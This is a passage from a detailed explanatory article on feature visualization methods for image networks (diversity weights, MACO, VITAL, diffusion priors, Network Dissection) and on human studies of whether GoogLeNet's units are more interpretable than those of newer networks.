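Here xₐ is one image in the set and w is the diversity weight. Gₐ is a table that records, for every pair of channels in a layer, how strongly the two channels are active in the same places. The cosine is high when two images have similar tables, so the second term penalizes sets of similar images.

If the weight w is too small, the images may all show the same thing, even for a polysemantic unit. If it is too large, the images activate the unit less, and *Feature Visualization* warns that unrelated content such as eyes can appear. No single value suits every unit, probably because a cosine can never exceed 1, while activations can differ greatly in size between units. A weight of 10 could overwhelm a unit whose activation peaks at 5 but barely affect one that reaches 500.

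Zimmermann's team therefore chose w separately for each unit:

1. They recorded the strongest activation that any dataset image produced.
2. They made images with no diversity term and checked that these exceeded it.
3. They set w to 1 and multiplied it by 10 until the images no longer activated the unit as strongly as the best dataset image.
4. They took six steps of binary search between the largest value that had worked and the value that had failed, to find the largest usable w.

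For example, if 1 and 10 work but 100 fails, the answer lies between 10 and 100. Halving that range six times reduces its width from 90 to about 1.4. If none of the six values works, the program keeps the images from the last weight that worked.

This is slow, partly because the computation for the diversity term grows with the square of the number of channels. Each attempt took two to 90 minutes on one GPU, and the example needs ten attempts, so a single unit could take from 20 minutes to 15 hours.

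The number of steps also has to vary, because a larger w makes the optimization harder. According to the study's main text, the program stops based on the relative activation, meaning the activation compared with a reference level. According to the appendix, it instead takes at least 2,500 steps and stops when the recent average of the gradient's size is no longer falling. The appendix uses the comparison with dataset images to determine which diversity weights are acceptable, not when to end a run.

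This procedure is a fairer basis for comparison than GoogLeNet's fixed settings. It also ensures that the optimizer has found strong inputs, since every accepted image activates its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. It can't ensure that people will understand the images, which is what the experiment was meant to measure. The researchers also say they could not revisit every design choice. They built on the existing software, so some of its other settings may still have favoured GoogLeNet.

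Their procedure can run on vision transformers, but it produced no coherent images. They considered one adapted method and were not satisfied with it, so they left transformers out of the part of the experiment that used optimized images.

### The risk of a strong prior

If a new network produces noisy pictures, an obvious response is to regularize more strongly. The strongest regularizers use a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that trains a second network, the generator G, to reconstruct photographs from 4,096 of CaffeNet's activations. The program then optimizes the generator's input h rather than the image:

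ĥ = arg maxₕ [ f(G(h)) − R(h) ]

The final image is G(ĥ). The program adjusts 4,096 numbers instead of about 155,000 pixel values, and it can produce only images that the generator can generate. The results look much more like photographs than images from earlier methods do.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether something in the picture comes from the network under study, the prior or both. For instance, a unit might detect only fur, but an image generator used as the prior might add a dog because few of its training images showed fur without one. The picture would be clearer but explain less accurately what the unit detects.

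Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator could represent more than ordinary photographs. When they trained a version of CaffeNet on images with the colour channels swapped, the optimized images had swapped colours too. They also applied the method to a network that writes captions, optimizing images to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird. This test, which didn't rely on the generator, confirmed the fault that the optimized images had suggested, in a network with a very different task from GoogLeNet's.

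Comparing networks is harder than finding a fault in one of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a prior may favour one network or dataset over another, and that architectures of different depths often need different settings. They trained their generator on CaffeNet's activations, so it might well suit CaffeNet better than GoogLeNet. With a weak regularizer, differences between two networks' pictures may instead come from their strides and pooling. An unclear picture from a new network is therefore weak evidence that the unit has no clear meaning, especially if natural exemplars for it share an obvious theme.

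## What had to change for deeper networks and vision transformers?

The 2017 recipe gives clear images of many GoogLeNet units, but on newer networks the images are often noisy or repetitive. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the recipe fails on modern architectures however many random movements the program applies. Researchers have since changed which units they visualize, how they constrain the image and sometimes how they train the network. Most of these changes make the images clearer, but several do so by adding information about real photographs, which makes it harder to tell how much of the image comes from the network.

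### Too much fine detail

Fel and colleagues measured how feature visualization fails on a vision transformer. They used the 2017 parameterization to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then averaged the strength of each spatial frequency across the images. The optimized images had much more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet's photographs. The researchers did not see this excess with two older networks, VGG and LeNet.

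They suspect that the recipe's frequency scaling stops working in very deep networks. This is plausible, because the scaling slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't limit how strong they can become. The measurement doesn't establish that depth is the cause, though, since a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth.

Despite the excess, vision transformers rely less than ResNets on fine detail in photographs. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy much less for the transformers. The optimizer apparently finds fine patterns that excite a transformer's units but matter little when the network classifies ordinary pictures.

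Part of the noise may come from the way a transformer divides the image into patches. Zhu and Cangelosi used gradients to alter photographs slightly so that a network would misclassify them. When they amplified the alterations tenfold, the vision transformer's showed a grid pattern that was absent or much weaker in ResNet50V2's. They suggest that the patches may cause the grid, but they also allowed the transformer's alterations to be five times as large as ResNet50V2's.

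### Which units to visualize in a transformer

Each block of a vision transformer contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. How well one patch's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value the first patch receives. The feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. In ViT-B/16, which Ghiasi and colleagues used for most of their examples, each patch is represented by 768 numbers. The feed-forward layer expands these to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU and reduces the result to 768 numbers.

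Visualizing the keys, queries and values produced mostly high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late blocks. The 3,072 units in the middle of the feed-forward layer produced far more readable images, which progressed from textures in early blocks to whole objects in late ones, as they do in convolutional networks. The researchers made such images for 38 transformers of several designs.

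They attribute the difference to crowding, meaning that the network has to store many more than 768 features in 768 numbers. This is essentially superposition. It fits their observation that the narrow layers were still partly readable in early blocks, where there may be fewer features to store. But the feed-forward units they visualized had also passed through GELU, while the keys, queries and values had not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of width from that of GELU.

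Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tested the idea more directly. For each of 1,000 photographs, they identified the six units in the network's final features that contributed most to its prediction. They then used Fel's method (explained below) to make one image that activated all six, and checked whether the network put this image in the same category as the photograph. They repeated the test with six directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of the units. Two of their networks were trained with DINO, which uses no category labels.

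| Network | Same category, six units | Same category, six autoencoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| ViT-S/8 (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder greatly improved the results for both transformers and made them worse for all three ResNets, which is what we would expect if transformer units are more mixed than ResNet units. Another possible explanation is that each autoencoder direction draws on many units, so six directions may carry more of the information behind a prediction than six units can. The test also measures whether the network, rather than a person, recognizes the image, and CaffeNet labeled an image a bell pepper when people saw only noise.

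The choice of units also affects how to read Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison of four networks. In the transformer's intermediate layers, they visualized the list of numbers that one block passes to the next, not the expanded list inside the feed-forward layer, and they showed only layers 1 to 5. They used 1,000 steps for every network and gave no numerical scores for image quality, so it is unclear whether other units or settings would have produced sharper pictures for the transformer.

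They suggest that larger models tend to have more abstract features, which are harder to turn into understandable images. The networks range from about 4.2 million parameters for MobileNet to 86 million for the transformer. Because there are only four networks and the largest is also the only transformer, the comparison can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

### Readable images with the help of noise

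Choosing the feed-forward units was not enough. Ghiasi and colleagues also changed the optimization. At each of 400 steps, their program makes eight altered copies of the image. It shifts each copy by up to 32 pixels, randomly changes its colours and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise is strong at first (a standard deviation of 0.5) and declines to zero by the last step. The program then looks for

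x̂ = arg maxₓ Σₖ [ Σₚ fₚ(Tₖ(x)) − λ · TV(Tₖ(x)) ]

Here Tₖ is the alteration that produces copy k, and fₚ is the unit's activation at patch p. TV is total variation, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, so the second term favours smooth images.

Zimmermann and colleagues rejected this adapted method for their 2023 experiment because of the noise. They argued that adding so much noise amounts to searching at random for images that activate the unit. When they removed or weakened the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They still followed Ghiasi's group in choosing feed-forward units.

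The objection is only partly convincing. As Ghiasi's group describes the method, the program adds noise to copies of the image and uses the gradient to update the original, so the search isn't purely random. In effect, it raises the average activation over many noisy versions of the image. This favours broad shapes, which survive the noise, over patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The random shifts in the 2017 recipe work in a similar way. Still, if an image is readable only with strong noise, its smoothness may come more from the noise than from the unit.

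The noise contains no objects, however, so it can't explain why a picture shows one thing rather than another. Ghiasi's group also compared the images with photographs. One optimized image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. This is good evidence that the image shows what that unit responds to, although the study did not test whether people could use the images to predict what else would activate a unit.

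The researchers tested one prediction from the generated images on real photographs, where no regularizer could influence the result. Images from transformers had more convincing backgrounds than images from convolutional networks, which suggested that transformers might make more use of backgrounds. With the main object masked out of ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 reached a normalized top-5 accuracy of 31.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for ResNet-50.

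### Fixing the strength of each frequency

Fel and colleagues deal with the excess of fine detail by making it impossible. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), sets every magnitude to its average in a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ̂ = arg max_φ E_τ [ f( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}) ) ) ], where r = E_photographs |F(x)|

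F splits an image into waves, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and E is an average. τ is a random alteration of the image.

Suppose an image contains just two waves, a broad one and a fine one, whose average magnitudes in photographs are 1 and 0.1. MACO keeps those magnitudes fixed and changes only the waves' phases, sliding the waves along until their crests fall where they excite the unit. Fel's group chose to optimize phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase.

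MACO runs for 256 steps and alters the image in only two ways, by adding weak noise and by taking random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also records where the gradients were strongest and can make the other areas transparent.

The researchers compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on two vision transformers (an ordinary one and FlexiViT) and ResNetV2, making images for 500 categories on each network. The plausibility score is the distance between an optimized image and photographs of its category, measured in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better. For the transfer score, they gave the images to six other classifiers and counted how often each chose the intended category.

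| Network | Plausibility, MACO | Plausibility, 2017 recipe | Transfer, MACO | Transfer, 2017 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

The transfer columns give the lowest and highest results among the six classifiers. Transfer scores are more persuasive than plausibility scores, because plausibility scores are higher for images that resemble photographs, and MACO builds one property of photographs into every image. An image that several other classifiers recognize probably shows something that belongs to the category. But a high transfer score isn't always desirable, because an image that exposed a fault found in only one network would probably transfer badly.

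It's less clear that the fixed magnitudes made the difference. In a separate experiment on FlexiViT, Fel's group removed parts of the method one after another. Full MACO had a plausibility score of 572, and the 2017 recipe had 673. (The scores in this experiment are much lower than those in the table, so they can only be compared with each other.) Without its crops, noise and transparency, MACO scored 707, while the 2017 recipe without its random movements scored 736. On FID, another measure of distance from real photographs, the 2017 recipe was slightly better than MACO when both were stripped down this way. Much of MACO's advantage on these measures therefore seems to depend on the alterations.

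Fel's group also tested the images on 174 people, using VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a different part covered each time, and judged which version would activate a category's output unit more. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than people who had seen images from the 2017 recipe. The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. Across all conditions, the transformer was harder to understand than the two convolutional networks.

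This is better evidence than the scores, because participants had to predict how the network would respond. But the experiment covered only output units. A recognizable picture of a shark may help just by revealing that the category is "shark", a hint the control group didn't have.

MACO's prior is fairly weak. Every unit gets the same magnitudes, which contain no objects, so the prior can't add a dog to a picture of fur. But it does limit what an image can show. A unit that responds best to fine, regular stripes may need more energy at one frequency than the average photograph has. Fel's group accepts that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including features it should not be using.

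### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations in several layers of the network are similar to those of real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. To visualize a category, it uses random photographs of that category as references. To visualize a unit inside the network, it uses the patches of photographs that activate the unit most.

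The program matches activations by rank. Suppose that a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the generated image, and 2, 4 and 0 in the reference. The program pairs the highest with the highest and the lowest with the lowest, so the targets for the generated image are 4, 0 and 2. It then reduces the mean squared difference

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢʳ)²

where zᵢ is an activation and zᵢʳ is its target. In this example, L = (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The positions of the activations in the reference don't matter, so the program does not simply copy a photograph. The number of strong activations does matter. An image with an eye in every corner scores badly unless the photographs are like that too.

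Plain matching would add irrelevant content to the images for units inside the network. For example, the image for a beak detector would contain grass, because many photographs of birds do. The program therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit before matching.

Görgün and colleagues compared their images with MACO's on five networks, including ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. They recorded how often the network being visualized classified an image as the intended category. They then repeated the test with CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and was not used to make the images.

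| Network | Own network, MACO | Own network, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

MACO's scores in the VITAL comparison are surprisingly low. MACO maximizes the logit of a category, but ResNet50 chose that category for only 29 per cent of the images. Görgün's group thinks that irrelevant features in the images raise the scores of other categories. In Fel's experiment, MACO images were made from ResNetV2, and even other classifiers recognized at least 82 per cent of them. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 put 92 per cent of its MACO images in the expected category. The networks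 and objectives differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the settings in the VITAL comparison did not suit MACO.

A network's accuracy on its own images is also a poor measure of their clarity. DeepInversion is an earlier method that generates images using statistics of a network's features. DenseNet121 correctly classified 100 per cent of the images DeepInversion generated from it, but CLIP recognized only 10 per cent of them.

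In one study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a category name and how well images of inner units fitted the photographs that activated those units. They also described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The result for inner units is partly circular, because VITAL had optimized its images to produce activations in the network similar to those produced by such photographs. The free descriptions avoid that problem and show that people can recognize the category, which is useful, but they don't show how the network recognizes it.

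VITAL uses much more information from photographs than MACO does, and those photographs are chosen for the category or unit being visualized. The objective used for the 2015 dumbbell images didn't include arms, so the arms that appeared were evidence about the network. But if VITAL's reference photographs of dumbbells include arms, an arm may appear in its image even if arms don't affect the "dumbbell" output. Weighting by relevance should reduce this risk, but only if the relevance estimates are accurate.

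### Sampling from a model of natural images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) relies on a still stronger prior. It begins by criticizing ordinary regularizers. An image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R is the regularizer, is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). Choosing a regularizer therefore means assuming that images follow a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)), and the resulting image reflects both this assumption and whatever activates the unit. The most probable image may also be very unlike a typical one.

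They look for a whole distribution of images instead. If p is the distribution of natural images, they want a distribution q that reaches a chosen average activation m and otherwise stays as close to p as possible:

minimize KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(x) / p(x) ) ], subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

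where β grows with m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 1 per cent of natural images give an activation of 1 and the rest give 0. If β is about 4.6, exp(β) is 99, so the activating images become 99 times as likely relative to the others. Under q, they make up half of all images. Their proportions among themselves stay as they were, so common examples of the feature remain common.

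In practice, the program uses a diffusion model in place of p. The model generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and at each step the program also adjusts the picture in the direction that raises the activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent image network, so their experiment doesn't show that the method works on vision transformers. They visualized 100 directions that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had learned in one layer, and adjusted each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the images. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. The four people and two AI raters also gave descriptions of the images,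 and these agreed more closely for the new method than for the other two.

However, raters can agree on a clear concept that is wrong, and the study did not ask them to predict the network's responses. In another experiment, the group steered images more and more strongly towards a fixed text prompt while keeping a feature's activation at roughly 16 to 18, and the content of the images changed substantially. Quite different images can therefore activate the same feature about equally, in which case something other than the feature, such as the guidance, determines which one the viewer sees.

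The researchers made this criticism of methods that use text, but it also applies to their own diffusion model. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Their method is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

### Changing the training instead

Networks with the same architecture can give very different images if their training differs. The clearest example is adversarial training, which makes a network robust to small changes in its input. During training, a program alters each image slightly to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly:

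min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct category, and δ is an alteration no larger than ε.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, maximized the activations of units in standard and robust networks without regularization. The images were often unsatisfying for the standard networks but easily recognizable for the robust ones. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that optimized images helped people significantly more with a robust ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one. Both versions have the same layers and residual connections, so these can't by themselves make a network's images unclear. Robust training reduces a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, so the result also supports the view that the noise comes from this sensitivity.

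Images from a robust network are clear without regularization, so their clarity doesn't come from an image prior. But they show what the robust network learned, and its features may differ from those of the standard network. A researcher who wants to understand an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore can't visualize the robust version instead.

Other kinds of training have different effects. In the test by Yamauchi and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognized somewhat fewer of the images made from its own units after DINO training than after ordinary training. Architecture made a much larger difference on this measure, since both transformers did far worse than either version of ResNet-50.

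CLIP's training with captions seems to change what the units represent. Ghiasi and colleagues compared transformers trained as classifiers with transformers from CLIP. In the CLIP models they found units that seemed to respond to views from above, to many copies of one object or to broad themes. Such units are probably not unique to transformers, because Goh and colleagues had already described "multimodal neurons" in a convolutional CLIP model in 2021. The optimized image for one unit in the CLIP transformers showed a disco ball, but the photographs that activated it most showed speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer, so Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that it represents music. For another unit, the optimized image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs suggested that any repeated object would activate it. Both optimized images were clear, but someone who saw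 only those images would probably have thought the units represented disco balls and crowds.

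## Are GoogLeNet's units easier to understand than other networks' units?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) says that GoogLeNet's neurons seem unusually meaningful. There are two main ways to test this claim. A program can check whether each unit responds to something people have a word for, and GoogLeNet ranks fairly low on this test. Alternatively, people can look at images that activate a unit and try to predict its response to new photographs. GoogLeNet does better on this test, but its lead is small, and some of it may come from how researchers chose the units.

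### Matching units with words

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares units with Broden, a collection of labelled pictures. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most of the pictures have labels for individual pixels, so a program can look up where the wheels or the grass are.

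Their method, Network Dissection, has four steps:

1. The program runs the pictures through the network and records the activations of each unit.
2. For each unit, it finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the region M where the unit exceeds that level.
4. It compares M with the region L that carries a given label.

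The comparison produces a score called intersection over union, which adds up pixels over all the relevant pictures:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The IoU is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, a low bar. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 3,000, and the two overlap on 200. The IoU is 200 / 3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though four-fifths of its region lies elsewhere. The researchers found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

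A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so fifty dog detectors add no more to the score than one. ResNet-152 scored highest, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

A wider layer has more units that might match a concept. When the researchers widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, it had detectors for many more concepts. But width can't explain why GoogLeNet came below VGG-16, because GoogLeNet's last module has 1,024 units and VGG-16's last convolutional layer has only 512. When the researchers divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG-16 came first.

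The ranking uses each network's last convolutional layer, which may have put GoogLeNet at a disadvantage because the optimized images for its last module are mostly collages. The GoogLeNet detectors that Zhou and Bau's group discuss as examples come from an earlier module, mixed4e.

The count also depends on which concepts Broden labels. A curve detector could be clear to a person and still score badly, because none of Broden's categories covers simple shapes. People also don't always agree with the program's labels. On AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of these labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 per cent of the descriptions written by other people in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

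GoogLeNet ranked fourth because its last layer has detectors for fewer of Broden's concepts than three of the other networks have. This is some evidence that its units aren't unusually meaningful, but the ranking doesn't measure how well a person can understand a typical unit.

### Rotating a layer

Zhou and Bau's group also asked whether single units are special, since any weighted combination of units could in principle be just as meaningful. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of those units. The new activations are a rotation of the originals, r = Q·f(x), where f(x) is the layer's list of activations and Q is a random orthogonal matrix.

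For example, suppose unit a detects dogs and unit b detects wheels. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first new unit responds to both dogs and wheels, while the second responds to wheels, but less when a dog is present. Neither can be described by a single word, but together they contain the same information as the original two.

The rotation left the AlexNet layer with 80 per cent fewer distinct detectors. The layer was no less useful, because the next layer can undo the rotation. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀ·r) gives the original answer. The researchers also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.7 per cent with the rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with the unrotated ones, so the network learned almost equally well from both.

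Given this result, another network could contain as much information about dogs and wheels as GoogLeNet does, and classify photographs just as well, while its individual units are much harder for a person to interpret. Comparing how understandable the units are therefore requires testing them directly, not just measuring accuracy. The rotation experiment used only AlexNet, though, so it doesn't show whether GoogLeNet's units correspond to words more closely than another network's.

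Training can have a similar effect to rotation. AlexNet had far fewer clear detectors when the researchers added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its layers as it learns. But ResNet-152 also uses batch normalization and still ranked first, so architecture and training evidently interact, and one ranking can't separate their effects.

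### Asking people to predict GoogLeNet's activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, directly tested how well people understand GoogLeNet's units. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to choose the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

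In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimized images and 92 per cent with natural exemplars. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were more confident with natural exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with optimized images and 91 per cent with natural exemplars.

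Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage here, because participants are answering questions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict a classifier's behaviour, but less convincing if the goal is to tell whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch, since two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range will often differ in both.

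The experiment also addressed the suspicion that GoogLeNet owes its reputation to well-chosen examples. Participants did slightly better on units that researchers had picked for clarity than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. However, the hand-picked units all came from the pooling branches of the modules, and the sample was small. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

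The two experiments used the same network and the same kind of images, yet the score for optimized images fell by 10 points from one to the other. Scores from this task therefore depend a good deal on who takes part and how the session is run, so GoogLeNet and ResNet scores can be safely compared only if they come from the same experiment.

### Nine networks in one experiment

Zimmermann and colleagues ran that experiment in 2023. They chose nine networks that differ in size, design and training:

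| Network | Reason for including it | Reference images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters | Natural and optimized |
| DenseNet-201 | Much deeper | Natural and optimized |
| ResNet-50 | Standard version, for comparison with three variants | Natural and optimized |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | Natural and optimized |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million | Natural and optimized |
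| WideResNet-50 | Wider layers | Natural and optimized |
| ViT-B | Transformer | Natural only |
| CLIP ViT-B | Transformer, training on 400 million images | Natural only |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional design, with 89 million parameters | Natural and optimized |

The transformers have no result for optimized images because the researchers could not make coherent ones with their procedure.

For each network, the researchers sampled 84 units by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. They made ten questions about each unit, each with different photographs, and three people answered each question. That gives 30 answers per unit and 2,520 per network for each kind of reference image. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After some practice, each answered 40 real questions, with five obvious ones mixed in to catch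 people who weren't paying attention.

The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. They used the 76,000 that passed all their quality checks and excluded people who answered too quickly, took too long or kept choosing the same position on the screen. A unit's score is the share of correct answers.

With natural exemplars, all nine networks scored about 80 per cent. (The study shows the averages only in a bar chart, without exact values.) No newer network did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the ordinary ViT did worse. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

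Optimized images helped less than natural exemplars for all seven networks tested with both. They helped significantly more for the robust ResNet-50 than for any other network except GoogLeNet, but still far less than natural exemplars did. Borowski's main finding therefore does not depend on GoogLeNet.

People also did not consistently find the same units easy to understand from photographs as from optimized images, though they tended to in a few networks. A network's rank can therefore depend on which kind of image people see.

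More accurate networks did not have clearer units either. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. People's scores had no visible relationship with accuracy when they used natural exemplars, but they scored lower on the more accurate networks when they used optimized images.

### How large is GoogLeNet's lead?

Zimmermann and colleagues describe their results in two ways that seem to conflict. They write that recent networks appear less interpretable than older ones, "hinting at a regression", but they report no practically relevant differences between any of the networks. On the project's web page, they make the stronger claim that GoogLeNet is "still more interpretable" than the other eight.

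The first two statements are compatible if the differences are real but small. Before the main experiment, the researchers decided that a gap between two networks would matter in practice if it reached 10 percentage points. ConvNeXt can score below GoogLeNet by less than that. The claim on the web page is harder to defend, because few of the differences in the study are significant.

The 10-point threshold comes from a pilot in which the study's first authors and other members of their laboratory answered questions about GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks differed by 10 points on average. The researchers judged a difference of this size to be relevant and used it to calculate how many units they needed. Someone who cares about smaller differences could reasonably set the threshold lower.

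The experiment could not have measured much smaller differences reliably, though. In the pilot, the standard deviation was about 15 points. If units vary by that much in general, the average over 84 units has a standard error of 15/√84, or about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance, especially since nine networks give 36 pairs to compare.

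The phrase "no practically relevant differences" is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' report that, for optimized images, the robust ResNet-50 had a substantial and significant advantage over the ordinary one. The phrase fits the results for natural exemplars better.

The evidence of a regression is stronger for optimized images. But there is also more reason to doubt that the regression reflects the units themselves, because the method for making these images was developed on GoogLeNet and may suit newer networks less well.

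The choice of layers may have favoured GoogLeNet with both kinds of image. The researchers drew its units only from the last layer of each Inception module, but for the other convolutional networks they also included normalization layers, which rescale the output of another layer. A later analysis by some of the same researchers, described below, found that units in normalization layers are mostly harder to interpret. GoogLeNet's lead might therefore be smaller in a comparison that treated every network's layers alike.

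### Less extreme photographs

All the scores so far come from the easiest version of the task, in which people choose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for two networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. The strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, and from the 95th and 85th percentiles in the harder versions. The reference images stayed the same.

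An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 12,000 of the roughly 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet would activate it more. But scores with natural exemplars dropped sharply at this level, and scores with optimized images fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version often lost their advantage in the harder ones.

The harder versions may have been unfair, because a unit might respond most strongly to cat faces and somewhat less strongly to car fronts, and reference images of cats would not help anyone recognize a car. Separate peaks in a unit's activations would suggest such a mixture, but the researchers checked 15 random units and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly. However, those units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder versions. A single hump also doesn't rule out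 a mixture, since cats and cars could activate a unit over much the same range.

Nobody therefore knows whether GoogLeNet would keep its small lead with less extreme photographs. Its score might well fall sharply, as the two ResNets' scores did. The ResNet results show that a score of about 80 per cent is a generous estimate of how well people understand a unit, because it covers only the extremes of the unit's behaviour.

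### Replacing people with a program

GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units by the researchers' count, and testing them all this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A program could answer the questions instead, by measuring how similar each of the two photographs looks to the reference images and choosing accordingly.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) took this approach with LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using the activations of a trained network. The paper reports that the program's results agreed with people's judgments on the early layers of ResNet-50 but were less accurate on later ones. One would expect this if early units respond to textures and colours, which a similarity measure can compare, while later units respond to things that may look quite different from one photograph to the next.

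Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automated version that reproduced the ranking of the networks in the 2023 experiment and predicted people's scores for individual units. Their companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, compares three similarity measures, from which they chose DreamSim.

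The researchers then applied it to all the units of 835 networks. The networks' averages all fell in a middle range, with larger differences only at the top and bottom of the ranking. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have lower scores. In the 2023 experiment, that pattern had appeared only with optimized images and in just seven networks. The much larger sample strengthens the evidence that newer, more accurate networks have somewhat less understandable units on average.

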